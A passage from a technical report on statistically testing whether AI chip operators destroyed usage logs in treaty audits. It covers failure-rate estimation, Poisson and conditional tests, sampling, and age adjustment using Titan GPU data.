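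The reasons for replacement may be a better guide. All four A100s replaced on Delta had failed to boot. The two replaced H100s had memory errors and had failed to substitute spare rows for faulty ones. A chip that won't boot probably can't report its log, but a chip with worn-out memory might still be able to. If so, the log-loss fraction will depend on how each chip model tends to fail, and an estimate for A100s could be badly wrong for H100s.

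For a log stored on the chip and not on a trusted server, the fraction of failures that destroy the log also depends on how the inspector reads it. Many dead chips would still have readable logs if the log's memory has a separate connection with its own power supply, but few would if the log can only be read through the chip's main processor.

Researchers could directly measure how often benign failures destroy logs by collecting chips that failed in ordinary use, trying to read each log with the audit's procedure, and recording the share they couldn't read. Overheating chips or raising their voltage would produce failures much faster, but those chips might lose their logs more often than chips that fail in service, so the trial has to use ordinary failures. It should also include failures that cleared after a reset, or else the audit should use a failure rate that counts only dead chips.

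Such a trial would have to be fairly large. The table shows what researchers could conclude if a tenth of the logs in their sample were unreadable, and what that would mean for the hypothetical site's 400 failures.

| Failed chips in the trial | Unreadable logs | 95% interval for the log-loss fraction | Expected count at the hypothetical site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5% to 18% | 20 to 70 |
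| 400 | 40 | 7% to 13% | 29 to 53 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8% to 12% | 33 to 48 |

After a trial with 100 chips, the inspector couldn't rule out an expected count of 64, the number of logs missing at the hypothetical site. A trial with 400 chips would rule it out, provided the failure rate was right.

A reference site with 20,000 chips and a 2% failure rate would produce 400 failures in one 90-day period. But at Delta's replacement rates, the same site would take between two and six years to produce 400 dead chips.

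If the reference site's chips already keep usage logs, the inspector can estimate the benign rate more simply by dividing the number of missing logs there by the chip-days. This avoids estimating the failure rate and the log-loss fraction separately, as well as the problem of matching definitions. A reference site of the same size that lost 40 logs in 90 days would put the expected count between about 29 and 54. Watching the site for a year, or adding a second site, would narrow the range. The three-part formula is mainly useful before such a site exists, and as a check afterwards.

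### How far the expected count can move

The expected count is very uncertain with the inputs now available. The next table combines three failure rates with three guesses at the log-loss fraction. The lowest failure rate comes from Meta's 32,000-GPU job, the middle one is invented for the hypothetical site, and the highest comes from the Solar Open cluster.

| Chips with a hardware failure in 90 days | 5% of logs lost | 10% of logs lost | 20% of logs lost |
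|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 2% | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 4.2% | 42 | 84 | 168 |

Sixty-four missing logs would be eight times the number expected in the top left cell and well under half the number expected in the bottom right. No statistical test can make up for this uncertainty in the expected count. The whole excess of 24 logs would disappear if the true failure rate were 3.2% instead of 2%, or if the true log-loss fraction were 16% instead of 10%. Either change multiplies the expected count by 1.6, and the failure rates of Meta's two sister clusters differed by a factor of 2.8.

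An inspector who doesn't know the site's true failure rate can still check for excess missing logs by also counting dead chips whose logs are readable. If the hypothetical site's hardware really does fail more often, it should have more dead chips both with and without readable logs. With a log-loss fraction of 50% among dead chips, 64 missing logs should come with about 64 dead chips that still have readable logs. If the operator destroyed 24 of the 64 missing logs and the rest were ordinary losses, only about 40 dead chips should have readable logs.

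An operator could defeat this check by killing another 24 chips and leaving their logs intact. But that would double the number of chips the operator has to kill, and the extra deaths would themselves look odd. The inspector should use only dead chips for this check, because an operator could easily fake any number of faults that clear after a reset.

### Who gains from a high figure

The operator has the best data on its site's benign loss rate, but also the strongest reason to exaggerate it. Each extra benign loss that the inspector expects lets the operator destroy one more log without creating an excess. If the operator persuaded the inspector that the benign rate was 0.32% instead of 0.2%, the hypothetical site's expected count would be 64, and the 24 extra missing logs would look normal.

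The operator could do this without falsifying records, by quoting a rate for all interruptions instead of one for GPU faults, choosing the worst months, or installing new health checks shortly before the measurement began, which tends to raise the recorded rate, as it did at Meta. An operator who knew that a period would serve as the baseline could also wreck some chips during it to get a lenient standard in every later audit.

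Figures that operators published before anyone used them for audits are less suspect. Meta's papers are about keeping training runs going, and a company has little reason to make its own data centers look unreliable. If anything, firms that want to attract customers or investors might understate their failures. Once a treaty depended on the numbers, operators would have more reason to overstate them.

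Manufacturers would normally prefer a low figure for the benign rate, since reliability helps to sell chips. But if audits kept flagging their customers, they would gain from a higher figure too. They see returned chips from many customers, which no single operator does, but they don't see the chips that customers throw away. Nvidia seems not to have published failure rates for chips in service. *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (Hoffman and Smith, 2026), a talk by two Nvidia engineers, mentions a failure rate of 0.01%, but only to illustrate how often things go wrong at a scale of 10,000 GPUs.

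The inspecting side has the opposite incentive to the operator, especially if it is a rival state, so it may favor a benign rate that is too low. That would produce accusations against honest sites, so the inspecting side shouldn't set the rate alone either.

Independent sites such as Delta have no obvious stake in the answer, but their data may not apply to the site being inspected. Delta replaced only six GPUs, too few for a precise rate. Its A100s averaged 51% utilization and its H100s 41%, compared with over 99% on the Solar Open cluster during stable training. Delta's H100s also share a module with an Nvidia CPU, whereas the H100s in many data centers are separate parts. An inspector who applied Delta's rate to a site that trains large models around the clock could easily accuse an honest operator.

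The best source for the benign failure rate would be a reference site that runs the same chip model in the same kind of server under a similar workload, monitored by staff from both sides. Until one exists, the inspector can give more weight to figures that go against the interests of whoever supplies them. An operator is more believable when it reports few chip failures, and a manufacturer when it reports many. Two such figures could serve as rough lower and upper limits for the benign rate. The inspector could then calculate the expected number of destroyed logs at both limits and treat an excess as solid only if it remains at the upper limit.

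## Testing the count with binomial and Poisson tests

If the benign rate is known, a spreadsheet can calculate the p-value for 64 missing logs against an expected 40 in one step. The calculation is harder when the rate is estimated, as it always is in practice.

### When the inspector knows the benign rate

The simplest model treats each chip as a coin that very rarely comes up heads. Each of the *N* chips has the same chance *q* of losing its log during the audit period, one chip's loss has no effect on any other's, and the inspector knows *q*. The number of missing logs then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of exactly *k* missing logs is

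C(*N*, *k*) × *q*ᵏ × (1 − *q*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* chips out of *N*. To get the p-value, the inspector adds up these terms from the observed count to *N*. For the hypothetical site, *N* is 20,000, *q* is 0.002 and the observed count is 64, so the p-value is 0.00028. About one honest audit in 3,500 would have that many missing logs.

A spreadsheet calculates this as one minus the chance of 63 or fewer. An easy mistake is to subtract the chance of 64 or fewer, which leaves out the observed count and here would give 0.00017.

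The Poisson distribution, which described the number of snapshots on a chip, gives nearly the same answer and needs only the expected count *m*. The chance of exactly *k* missing logs is

e^(−*m*) × *m*ᵏ / *k*!

With *m* = 40, the chance of 64 or more is 0.00029. The binomial and Poisson results both round to 0.0003. The Poisson test is more convenient when chips are added or removed during the audit, because the inspector can calculate *m* directly from chip-days.

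The Poisson distribution approximates the binomial well when each chip's chance *q* of losing its log is small. *Bounding distributional errors via density ratios* (Dümbgen, Samworth and Wellner, 2019) shows that the binomial probability of any set of counts, however unlikely, is at most 1/(1 − *q*) times the Poisson probability. At a benign rate of 0.2%, that factor is 1.002, so the approximation can't make an honest site look noticeably more suspicious than the exact binomial test would. If 20% of chips normally lost their logs, the Poisson standard deviation would be about 12% too large, and the inspector would miss some real excesses.

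Dümbgen and colleagues also cover chips with unequal chances of losing a log, where the limit depends on the largest individual chance. Failures at real sites are very uneven. If 5% of the hypothetical site's servers had 64% of its missing logs, matching the spread of failures that Ma and colleagues found, a chip on one of those servers would have a 2.6% chance of losing its log. The Poisson p-value would then be too low by at most a factor of 1.03. The inspector can therefore drop the assumption of equal chances, as long as the chances add up to the right expected count.

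The assumption that chips fail independently matters much more. When one failed power supply takes down eight chips, the model counts eight independent failures, so chips that fail together need their own correction.

The inspector uses this calculation to set an alarm threshold, the lowest count that an honest site would reach with a probability no higher than the chosen false alarm rate. With 40 missing logs expected, the chance of 55 or more is 1.4% and the chance of 56 or more is 0.97%. The threshold for a 1% false alarm rate is therefore 56, and the hypothetical site's count is well above it.

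*Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (Pandey, Dang and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when the true distribution isn't Poisson, for Microsoft's Azure cloud, where engineers test whether a new feature makes machines fail more often. It shows that using the wrong distribution for the no-change case doesn't affect the trade-off between false alarms and missed problems. Any one-sided test of a count raises an alarm above some threshold, and a wrong distribution only misplaces that threshold. An inspector with plenty of records from honest sites could therefore adjust the threshold until the false alarm rate was right. Without such records, the inspector wouldn't know that the threshold was wrong.

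### Exact sums and normal approximations

Many textbooks replace the exact sum with a normal distribution (a bell curve). The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, so 64 is 24/√40 = 3.8 standard deviations above 40. Under the normal distribution, the chance of a count at least that high is 0.00007, a quarter of the exact figure. The approximation is too low because a Poisson distribution has a longer upper tail than a bell curve. Using the approximation would also set the alarm at 55, where the real false alarm rate is 1.4%.

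The normal approximation is less accurate at smaller sites, where fewer missing logs are expected. If an inspector expected four missing logs and found ten, the approximation would give a p-value of 0.0013, but the exact Poisson p-value is 0.008.

Another version divides by the square root of the observed count, which gives 24/√64 = 3 standard deviations and a p-value of 0.0013, more than four times the correct value. Cousins, Linnemann and Tucker, in *Evaluation of three methods for calculating statistical significance*, attribute this formula to confusing a test for whether there is any excess with an estimate of the size of an excess already known to exist. They compared many such formulas on data from particle physics and gamma-ray astronomy, and found that most of the bad ones make the evidence look stronger than it is. In an audit, those errors would count against honest operators.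 Any statistics package can do the exact sum, so there is little reason to take that risk.

### An interval for the site's own rate

To see how high the site's loss rate might be, the inspector can calculate an exact confidence interval from the observed count. A p-value doesn't give this range.

The lower end of a 95% interval is the rate at which 64 or more missing logs would turn up 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which 64 or fewer would turn up 2.5% of the time. These limits correspond to expected counts of 49.3 and 81.7, so the interval for the site's loss rate is 0.25% to 0.41% per audit. The benign rate of 0.2% is below the interval.

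The interval and the test use the same calculation. To match a one-sided test with a 1% false alarm rate, an inspector can calculate just the lower end of the interval, using 1% in place of 2.5%. This gives a rate of at least 0.23%. The test raises an alarm whenever this lower limit is above the benign rate.

The interval also helps when the two sides disagree about the benign rate, because it shows which rates are consistent with 64 missing logs.

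### Comparing the site with a reference site

So far we have treated the expected count of 40 as known. Suppose instead that we estimate it from a reference site, where 60 of 30,000 chips (also 0.2%) lost their logs over the same 90 days. That count of 60 is subject to chance and could easily have been 50 or 70.

Przyborowski and Wilenski published the standard way to handle this in 1940. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, retell their example of a sack of clover seed. The seller examines 100 grams and finds no seeds of dodder, a weed, while the buyer examines another 100 grams and finds three. If both samples came from equally clean seed, each dodder seed was equally likely to turn up in either sample, so the chance that all three would be in the buyer's is ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%. This calculation doesn't depend on how common dodder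 normally is.

The inspector can treat missing logs in the same way. The two sites lost 124 logs between them, 64 of them at the site under audit. That site has 20,000 of the 50,000 chips, so if both sites have the same loss rate, each missing log had a 40% chance of being there, and the expected number is 49.6. The p-value is the chance of 64 or more under that assumption, which is 0.006. Statisticians call this the conditional test because it takes the combined total as given. If the audits differ in length, the inspector uses chip-days in place of chips.

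An inspector who treated the reference site's 0.2% as exact would get a p-value of 0.0003, about twenty times too low. The p-value depends strongly on the size of the reference site. At the same 0.2% loss rate, it would be 0.04 if the site had 10,000 chips and 20 missing logs, and 0.0005 if it had 300,000 chips and 600 missing logs.

One rough correction is to add a standard deviation to the expected count and then treat the sum as known. Here that means using about 45 instead of 40, which gives 0.005, close to the right answer. But Cousins and colleagues found that this method still badly overstates the evidence when there are less reference data than data under test.

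Researchers disagree about whether the conditional test is the best one available. Pandey and colleagues call it the most powerful test for comparing two Poisson rates, at any false alarm rate, but Krishnamoorthy and Thomson found their alternative, the E-test, more powerful. The claims conflict because counts are whole numbers, while the theorem behind the optimality claim assumes continuous quantities, as Cousins and colleagues point out. With whole numbers, the conditional test usually can't have a false alarm rate of exactly 1%, so its actual rate is lower, which reduces its power.

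The difference is large only when the counts are small. When the clover example is tested for a difference in either direction, the conditional test gives a p-value of 0.25 and the E-test gives 0.09. To detect a rate of 10 against a rate of 8 with 80% power, the conditional test needs 29 samples from each source and the E-test needs 28. With 124 missing logs, an inspector would gain little from the E-test. The E-test's false alarm rate also sometimes slightly exceeds the stated rate, whereas the conditional test's never does if the counts are Poisson. The conditional test therefore seems the better choice when a false alarm means accusing somebody, even though it has slightly less power.

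The conditional test can also include a margin, because two honest sites rarely have identical rates. The parties might agree that a site may lose logs at up to 1.25 times the reference rate. The inspector would then count the audited site's 20,000 chips as 25,000, which raises the chance that a given missing log is from that site from 40% to 45%. The p-value becomes 0.10, so the excess is no longer convincing. The same method gives a 95% interval of 1.1 to 2.3 for the ratio of the two sites' rates.

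### One-sided and two-sided tests

All the p-values for the hypothetical site are one-sided, so they count only results with too many missing logs. A two-sided test also counts results with too few, and the usual way to get its p-value is to double the one-sided figure. Doubling gives 0.012 for the comparison with the reference site, so only the one-sided test raises an alarm at a 1% false alarm rate.

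A one-sided test is appropriate because destroying logs can only raise the count of missing logs. But the parties have to choose it before anyone sees the data, since switching from a two-sided test afterwards halves the p-value without any new evidence.

A surprisingly low count still deserves attention, because the agreed benign rate may be too high or the operator may have quietly removed dead chips from the site. The inspector can look into this separately, without treating the low count as grounds for an alarm.

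### Estimating the rate from the site under test

The test can never raise an alarm if auditors estimate the benign rate from the audited site's own losses, as they might when no similar site exists. The expected count would then always equal the observed count. For example, 64 missing logs among 20,000 chips is a rate of 0.32%, which makes the expected count 64 and the p-value about 0.5. The p-value would also be about 0.5 if the site had lost 640 logs.

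Pooling the two sites' data is a less obvious form of the same mistake. Together the sites lost 124 logs from 50,000 chips, a rate of about 0.25%. An inspector who applied that rate to the audited site would expect 49.6 missing logs and get a p-value of 0.03 from the Poisson formula, five times the correct 0.006. Any logs the operator destroyed raise the expected count as well as the observed one. The conditional test also uses the total of 124, but only to work out how the losses should divide between the sites, so it doesn't have this problem.

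Earlier audits of the same site are a somewhat better baseline, but only if the operator wasn't already destroying logs. Cousins and colleagues take their baseline from a control region where they expect no signal. Gamma-ray astronomers, for example, point the telescope at an empty patch of sky near the suspected source. An inspector could similarly use a reference site where the operator under audit has no access to the chips.

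### When the rate itself is uncertain

The conditional test allows for chance variation at the reference site, but it assumes that the two sites' underlying rates are equal or differ by no more than an agreed margin. A more general approach is to average the Poisson p-value over a range of plausible benign rates, giving more weight to the more plausible rates.

A gamma distribution is a convenient way to describe the range. It covers only positive values, leans towards a longer upper tail, and can be made as wide or narrow as the evidence requires. Let *m* be the mean expected count and *f* the uncertainty in the rate, expressed as its standard deviation divided by its mean. If the expected count follows a gamma distribution and the missing logs follow a Poisson distribution around it, the count has a negative binomial distribution. With *a* = 1/*f*², the chance of exactly *k* missing logs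 is

Γ(*k* + *a*) / (*k*! × Γ(*a*)) × (*a*/(*a* + *m*))^*a* × (*m*/(*a* + *m*))^*k*

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. Spreadsheets and statistics packages can calculate this too.

The next table gives the results for the hypothetical site, with a mean expected count of 40 throughout.

| Uncertainty in the benign rate | p-value for 64 missing logs | Alarm for a 1% false alarm rate |
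|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0003 | 56 |
| 10% | 0.002 | 60 |
| 20% | 0.02 | 68 |
| 30% | 0.06 | 78 |

With 30% uncertainty, the site passes the test at a 1% false alarm rate and even at 5%. An operator could destroy 30 logs and, on average, still stay below the alarm threshold.

Physicists often use a normal distribution for the uncertain rate instead. Cousins and colleagues found that this always gave stronger evidence than the gamma version in their comparisons, partly because the normal distribution gives less weight to true rates far above the estimate. They also adopt the rule of thumb that a result from the normal version becomes unreliable as it approaches 1/*f* standard deviations. At 30% uncertainty, that is about 3.3 standard deviations, or a p-value of about 0.0004. Any lower p-value would depend on the exact shape of the rate's distribution, which nobody has measured.

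If the inspector starts by treating all rates as equally plausible and updates on the reference site's count, the result is a gamma distribution. Cousins and colleagues also prove that averaging over this distribution gives exactly the same p-value as the conditional test. The starting assumption has little effect with this much data. *Criteria for projected discovery and exclusion sensitivities of counting experiments* (2020) also treats all rates as equally plausible, which here puts the mean expected count at 40.7. The formula in *Objective Bayesian analysis of "on/off" measurements* (2014) would put it at 40.3.

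A reference site with 60 missing logs leaves the rate about 13% uncertain, while one with only about ten leaves it about 30% uncertain. But a larger reference site reduces only the uncertainty from chance. It doesn't show how far the audited site's true rate differs from the reference site's. The uncertainty from that difference may exceed 30%, given that the failure rates of Meta's two sister clusters differed by a factor of 2.8.

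### Why large sites don't solve the problem

More chips would seem to make the test more precise, and with a known rate they do. The variance of the negative binomial count has two parts:

variance = *m* + (*f* × *m*)²

The first part is counting noise, the chance variation around the expected count. The second is uncertainty about the expected count itself. The standard deviation from counting noise grows with the square root of the expected count, while the standard deviation from uncertainty in the rate grows in direct proportion to it. The two are equal when *m* is 1/*f*², which is 100 expected logs at 10% uncertainty and about 11 at 30%. The hypothetical site is well past that point, with 6.3 logs of counting noise and 12 of rate uncertainty.

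A site ten times as large, with 200,000 chips, would expect 400 missing logs. If the inspector knows the rate of missing logs, the alarm threshold for a 1% false alarm rate is about 450. With 30% uncertainty in the rate of missing logs, the threshold is about 740. An operator could destroy the logs of all 314 chips in Shavit's example of a 280-billion-parameter training run, and the expected number of missing logs would be 714, still below the threshold.

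A 60% excess at this site would be 640 missing logs. If the benign rate were known exactly, that would be 12 standard deviations above the expected count and would almost never occur by chance. With 30% uncertainty in the rate, the p-value is 0.04, barely lower than at the site with 20,000 chips. Adding more chips would not bring it below about 0.036, because there is about a 3.6% chance that the benign rate is at least 60% higher than the estimate. To get a lower p-value, the inspector has to learn more about the benign rate, for example by watching several comparable reference sites and measuring how much their rates differ.

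### When the inspector reads only a sample

Reading every log may be too expensive, particularly if the logs are stored on the chips and someone has to examine each chip. Suppose the inspector picks 5,000 of the 20,000 chips at random and finds 16 missing logs, the same proportion as 64 missing logs across the whole site.

The inspector can test this against a benign rate of 0.2% using the same binomial or Poisson formula with 5,000 chips. The expected count is 10 and the p-value is 0.05, so reading only a quarter of the logs makes a very strong result marginal.

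The hypergeometric distribution answers a different question: whether the sample fits a total that the operator has declared. Suppose the operator states that exactly 40 logs are missing across the site. If *L* of *N* logs are missing and the inspector reads *n* of them, the chance that *k* of the missing ones are in the sample is

C(*L*, *k*) × C(*N* − *L*, *n* − *k*) / C(*N*, *n*)

If the true total is 40, the chance of finding 16 or more missing logs in the sample is 0.026. This is lower than 0.05 because the declaration fixes the total, whereas a benign rate only fixes its average. Each of the 40 missing logs has a one in four chance of being in the sample, so a binomial distribution with 40 trials gives almost the same answer and is simpler to calculate. Dümbgen and colleagues' limits imply that the exact probability can't exceed the binomial one by more than 0.2%.

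The inspector can do much better by requiring the operator to list the chips with missing logs before the inspector draws the sample. Even one sampled chip with a missing log that isn't on the list then shows that the list is wrong, unless the chip failed after the operator submitted the list. If the operator lists 40 chips and leaves out another 24, a random sample of 5,000 has a 99.9% chance of including at least one of the 24. A sample of about 2,350 would have a 95% chance.

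The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states don't divert nuclear material, similarly chooses sample sizes that give it a good chance of finding at least one defective item. Its formula is an approximation, but *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* shows that the exact sample size is at most three items smaller in all the cases that matter for its inspections.

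A list of missing logs also removes the operator's easiest way to hide an excess. If the operator lists all 64 missing logs, the sample will confirm the list, and the inspector can test the full count of 64 against the expected 40 after reading only a fraction of the logs.

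## Adjusting the expected count for chip age and burn-in

The expected count of 40 is based on every chip at the hypothetical site having the same 0.2% chance of losing its log. Unequal chances barely affect the Poisson test as long as they add up to the right expected count, but differences in chip age can make that count wrong. If the reference site's chips are two years old and the audited operator has just installed thousands of new ones, the reference rate may be much too low, which would make an honest operator look guilty.

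### How failure rates change with age

The hazard at a given age is the failure rate among chips still working at that age. Suppose 100 of 1,000 chips fail in their first year and 90 in their second. Only 900 chips are still working when the second year starts, so the hazard is 10% in both years.

If chips can fail for several reasons, the total hazard is the sum of the hazards from each cause. *SSH-Net* uses this rule to model different kinds of GPU failure together. The rule also explains the bathtub curve, the standard picture of equipment failure, in which the hazard starts high, stays low and flat for some years, then rises again. Manufacturing defects produce a hazard that falls with age, because the weakest chips fail first. Accidents such as power surges produce a roughly constant hazard, and wear produces a rising one.

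Engineers often describe each part of the curve with a Weibull distribution, whose hazard at age *t* is

*h*(*t*) = (*k*/*η*) × (*t*/*η*)^(*k* − 1)

Here *η* is the age by which 63% of chips fail, and the shape parameter *k* determines whether the hazard falls, stays constant or rises with age.

| Shape *k* | Hazard as chips age | Failures in the second year for each one in the first |
|---|---|---|
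| 0.5 | Falls | 0.4 |
| 1 | Stays constant | 1 |
| 2 | Rises in proportion to age | 3 |
| 5 | Rises with the fourth power of age | 31 |

The last column assumes that few chips fail, so nearly all of them reach the second year. A single Weibull distribution can't model the full bathtub curve because its hazard rate can't fall and then rise.

During burn-in, manufacturers run new chips at high temperature and voltage and discard the ones that fail. This reduces early failures in service only while the hazard is falling. With a Weibull shape of 0.5, a burn-in equivalent to 30 days of ordinary use would prevent about 42% of the failures in a chip's first 90 days of service. It would prevent none if the hazard were constant, and if the hazard were rising, it would age the chips and make failures more likely.

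Factory burn-in also can't catch damage in shipping or mistakes in installation. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) reports that Titan's staff had to repair its GPUs in three rounds. Two of those rounds were on the mechanical assembly, which a test of the bare chip wouldn't have checked.

Many sites also test new hardware before regular use. If the audited site's register lists chips from the day they arrive, its count includes logs lost during testing, so the benign rate for new chips has to include them too. A rate based on figures like Delta's, which leave out the testing phase, would be too low.

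### Titan's failures at three and a half years

The best public record of accelerator failures by age comes from Titan, and it doesn't look much like the bathtub curve. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, 2018) reports that the machine at first had about one failure a week, rather than the projected one a day. GPU failures began to rise in July 2015. Double-bit errors ended 47 jobs in the first two months of 2016, compared with 58 in all of 2015. Losses peaked at an average of 12 nodes a day, when Titan had been in service for three and a half years.

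A manufacturing defect caused this pattern, although it looks like wear. *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* (Wang, Oral and colleagues, 2019) traces most of the failures to the wrong type of resistor on the GPU boards. Silver sulfide formed on the resistors and eventually broke the circuit. This could happen even on an idle GPU, as long as current was flowing through the resistor. The GPU chip itself was fine, but staff had to replace the whole module because they couldn't easily repair the board.

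Ostrouchov and colleagues drew on more than 100,000 GPU-years of service and made the data public. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* uses the records of the 19,319 GPUs that entered Titan before 2016. Of these, 1,127 first failed by losing their connection to the server and 3,093 by having a double-bit memory error. The other 15,099 had neither failure while under observation. Staff replaced some of them early as a precaution, so the 22% that failed understates the share that would have failed eventually.

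Lost connections and a large group of the memory failures clustered at around 3.5 years. The Weibull shape for lost connections was about 5, so a GPU's hazard rose about 16-fold when its age doubled. Fitting the memory failures required a mixture of two Weibull distributions. About 60% of the GPUs were in a group with a shape of about 7. The other 40% had fitted lifetimes so long that fewer than 1% of them would have had a memory failure while Titan was running. That would make sense if the defect affected only some of the boards, but the paper had no direct information about causes.

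The newer GPUs had too few failures to support a similar model. The researchers who compiled the data attribute the difference between the batches to different failure mechanisms. But even the oldest GPUs in the newer batch were only about three years and seven months old when Titan shut down in August 2019, so they had barely reached the age at which failures in the older batch peaked.

### Heat and position

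A GPU's position also had a large effect on how long it lasted. Each of Titan's cabinets had three cages of GPUs, stacked vertically, and cool air entered from below. In the fitted model, GPUs in the bottom cage lasted about twice as long before losing their connection as those in the top cage. Because the hazard rose so steeply with age, this twofold difference meant that a GPU in the top cage had nearly 30 times the hazard of a GPU of the same age in the bottom cage. The effect on memory failures was a little weaker. GPUs in the row of cabinets next to a wall also tended to fail earlier, possibly because heat escaped less easily there.

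Clark, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions*, studied only lost connections. About 6% of the older GPUs lost a connection, but at some cabinet positions more than 15% did. The top cage was again the worst. Their model measures how close cabinets are both by distance across the room, which affects cooling, and by network cabling, which affects which GPUs work on the same job.

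The two papers disagree about which of the four GPUs in each slot were higher up. Clark and colleagues put the shorter-lived pair above the other two, which fits the heat explanation, while the earlier paper puts that pair below. An inspector adjusting for height would have to check the layout in person.

Other reanalyses are mainly about method. *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tests faster ways of fitting such models. *SSH-Net* (2026) divides a GPU's life into equal age bins, treats the hazard as constant within each bin and penalizes large jumps between neighboring bins. Since all of these papers use the same Titan data, their agreement about heat and position isn't independent confirmation.

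### Can a 2012 GPU stand in for an H100?

The ages at which Titan's GPUs failed shouldn't be used to predict when current chips will fail. The failures at three and a half years came from a bad resistor on one board design, which is no reason to expect H100s to fail at the same age. The hardware is also different. Titan used Nvidia K20Xs, with 6 GB of ordinary graphics memory and one GPU per node. An H100 has stacked memory, usually shares a server with seven others and can draw about three times as much power as a K20X.

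No published study seems to give failure rates by age for A100s, H100s or later chips. Delta's A100 record is about a year too short to reach the age at which Titan's failures peaked. The Solar Open cluster's B200s have no later figures to compare with the early ones. The first H100s reached customers in late 2022, so even the oldest are only about four years old.

Titan still shows how much failure rates can vary within one fleet. After three years with few failures, the failure rate of one chip model rose more than 80-fold, and GPUs of the same age differed greatly depending on their location. An inspector therefore needs failure rates from chips of the same model, age and batch as those under audit.

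### Adding up the expected count by age band

Indirect standardization corrects for age. Epidemiologists use it to compare deaths in towns whose residents have different ages, and an inspector can use the same steps:

1. Divide the chips at both sites into bands by age and manufacturing batch.
2. Calculate the benign rate in each band at the reference site.
3. Multiply each rate by the number of chips in that band at the audited site.
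4. Add up the results to get the expected count.

Suppose that 4,000 of the hypothetical site's 20,000 chips are new and lose their logs at three times the usual rate. That multiple is invented but not extreme, since chips with a Weibull shape parameter of 0.5 fail about three times as often in their first 90 days as in their third 90 days.

| Band | Chips | Benign rate over 90 days | Expected missing logs |
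|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4,000 | 0.6% | 24 |
| Older | 16,000 | 0.2% | 32 |
| Total | 20,000 | | 56 |

The expected count rises from 40 to 56, and the Poisson p-value for 64 missing logs rises from 0.0003 to about 0.16. An honest site with this mix of ages would have at least 64 missing logs in about one audit in six. This result is sensitive to the rate at which new chips lose logs. If they lost logs at twice the usual rate, the expected count would be 48 and the p-value about 0.016. At four times the usual rate, the expected count would be 64 and there would be no excess.

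This calculation assumes that the 0.2% rate comes from older chips only. If a tenth of the reference site's chips were new, an overall rate of 0.2% would mean 0.17% for older chips and 0.5% for new ones, giving an expected count of about 47 at the audited site and a p-value of 0.009. If a fifth were new, as at the audited site, the expected count would return to 40, because it needs correcting for age only when the two sites' age profiles differ.

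Titan shows how large the correction can be. After staff had replaced about half the GPUs, Zimmer and colleagues estimated that the 9,500 new ones were failing at a rate of one a day and the 9,188 old ones at five a day. At those rates, the machine would have 90 + 450 = 540 failures in 90 days. An inspector who applied the new GPUs' rate to the whole machine would expect 177, and one who applied the old GPUs' rate would expect 915. The new GPUs had the lower estimated failure rate, so an inspector can't assume that newer chips always raise the expected count.

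Chips also age during an audit. If the first band ends at 90 days, a chip that is 30 days old when a 90-day audit starts should contribute 60 chip-days to that band and 30 to the next. Each band should have its own rate of missing logs, not just of failures, because the log-loss fraction may also change with age.

The bands also let the inspector check whether age explains the losses. If new chips are the reason for the high total, they should account for a large share of it. Suppose that only 14 of the 64 missing logs came from new chips. The total would still be unremarkable, but the older chips would have 50 missing logs against an expected 32. The p-value for that band is 0.002, or 0.004 after doubling to account for testing two bands. The operator would then need another explanation for the losses.

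### Where the adjustment can go wrong

Narrow age bands match the chips' ages more closely but leave fewer losses for estimating each rate. A reference site with 27,000 older chips and 3,000 new ones would match the rates in the table if 54 older chips and 18 new ones lost their logs. But the 95% interval for a count of 18 runs from about 11 to 28, so the 4,000 new chips at the audited site could account for 14 to 38 expected losses. Using the negative binomial formula to allow for chance variation in both of the reference site's bands raises the p-value for 64 missing logs from 0.16 to about 0.23.

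The method is unreliable in bands with very little data. If a band at the reference site had 400 chips and no missing logs, its estimated rate would be zero, which would imply that even one loss in the same band at the audited site was impossible. But a true rate of up to about 0.75% would be consistent with those data. The inspector could merge neighboring bands until each has at least ten losses at the reference site, or smooth the rates across bands as *SSH-Net* does. Merging a good batch with a bad one would hide the difference the bands are meant to capture, so it's better to merge ages within a batch first.

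Replacements make a chip's age harder to determine. When an operator replaces a dead chip with a new one, the rack position stays the same but the age of the chip in it resets to zero. A chip that moves to another server keeps its age, although the move may expose it to new installation faults. The register should therefore record each chip's manufacture date and every installation date. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's public Titan dataset makes a similar distinction by marking GPUs that were removed from the machine and not reinstalled in another position.

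New chips are also likely to sit close together. *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure* examined replacement decisions at 14,344 GPU positions on Titan and found that failures and recent replacements nearby made staff more likely to replace a GPU. An average age for the whole site would hide such clusters.

The operator also has a reason to misstate chip ages. In the worked example, each older chip labelled as new raises the expected count by 0.004, so relabelling 6,000 of them would hide 24 destroyed logs. Dates should come from the manufacturer's shipping records or from the first heartbeat that reached the trusted server, not from the operator alone.

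A bad batch is the hardest case, because an operator can cite one truthfully or use it as an excuse. An inspector who had set Titan's benign rate from its first years would have expected about 13 failures in 90 days. At the peak rate there would have been 1,080, enough to trigger an alarm at any reasonable threshold. An undiscovered defect can therefore cause a false alarm at an honest site if the expected rate comes from older data.

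But a real defect should leave evidence that the operator can't easily fake. The same batch should be failing at other sites, and a laboratory should be able to find the damaged part. The manufacturer may also be able to predict which chips will fail. Nvidia built a model of Titan's failures from the GPUs' age, location and exposure to heat, and at the peak it was more than 90% accurate. In an audit, the manufacturer could give the inspector a list of the chips it expects to fail before anyone opens the logs, and keep the list from the operator, who might otherwise destroy only chips on it. If most of the missing logs belonged to listed chips, the bad-batch explanation would be much more believable.

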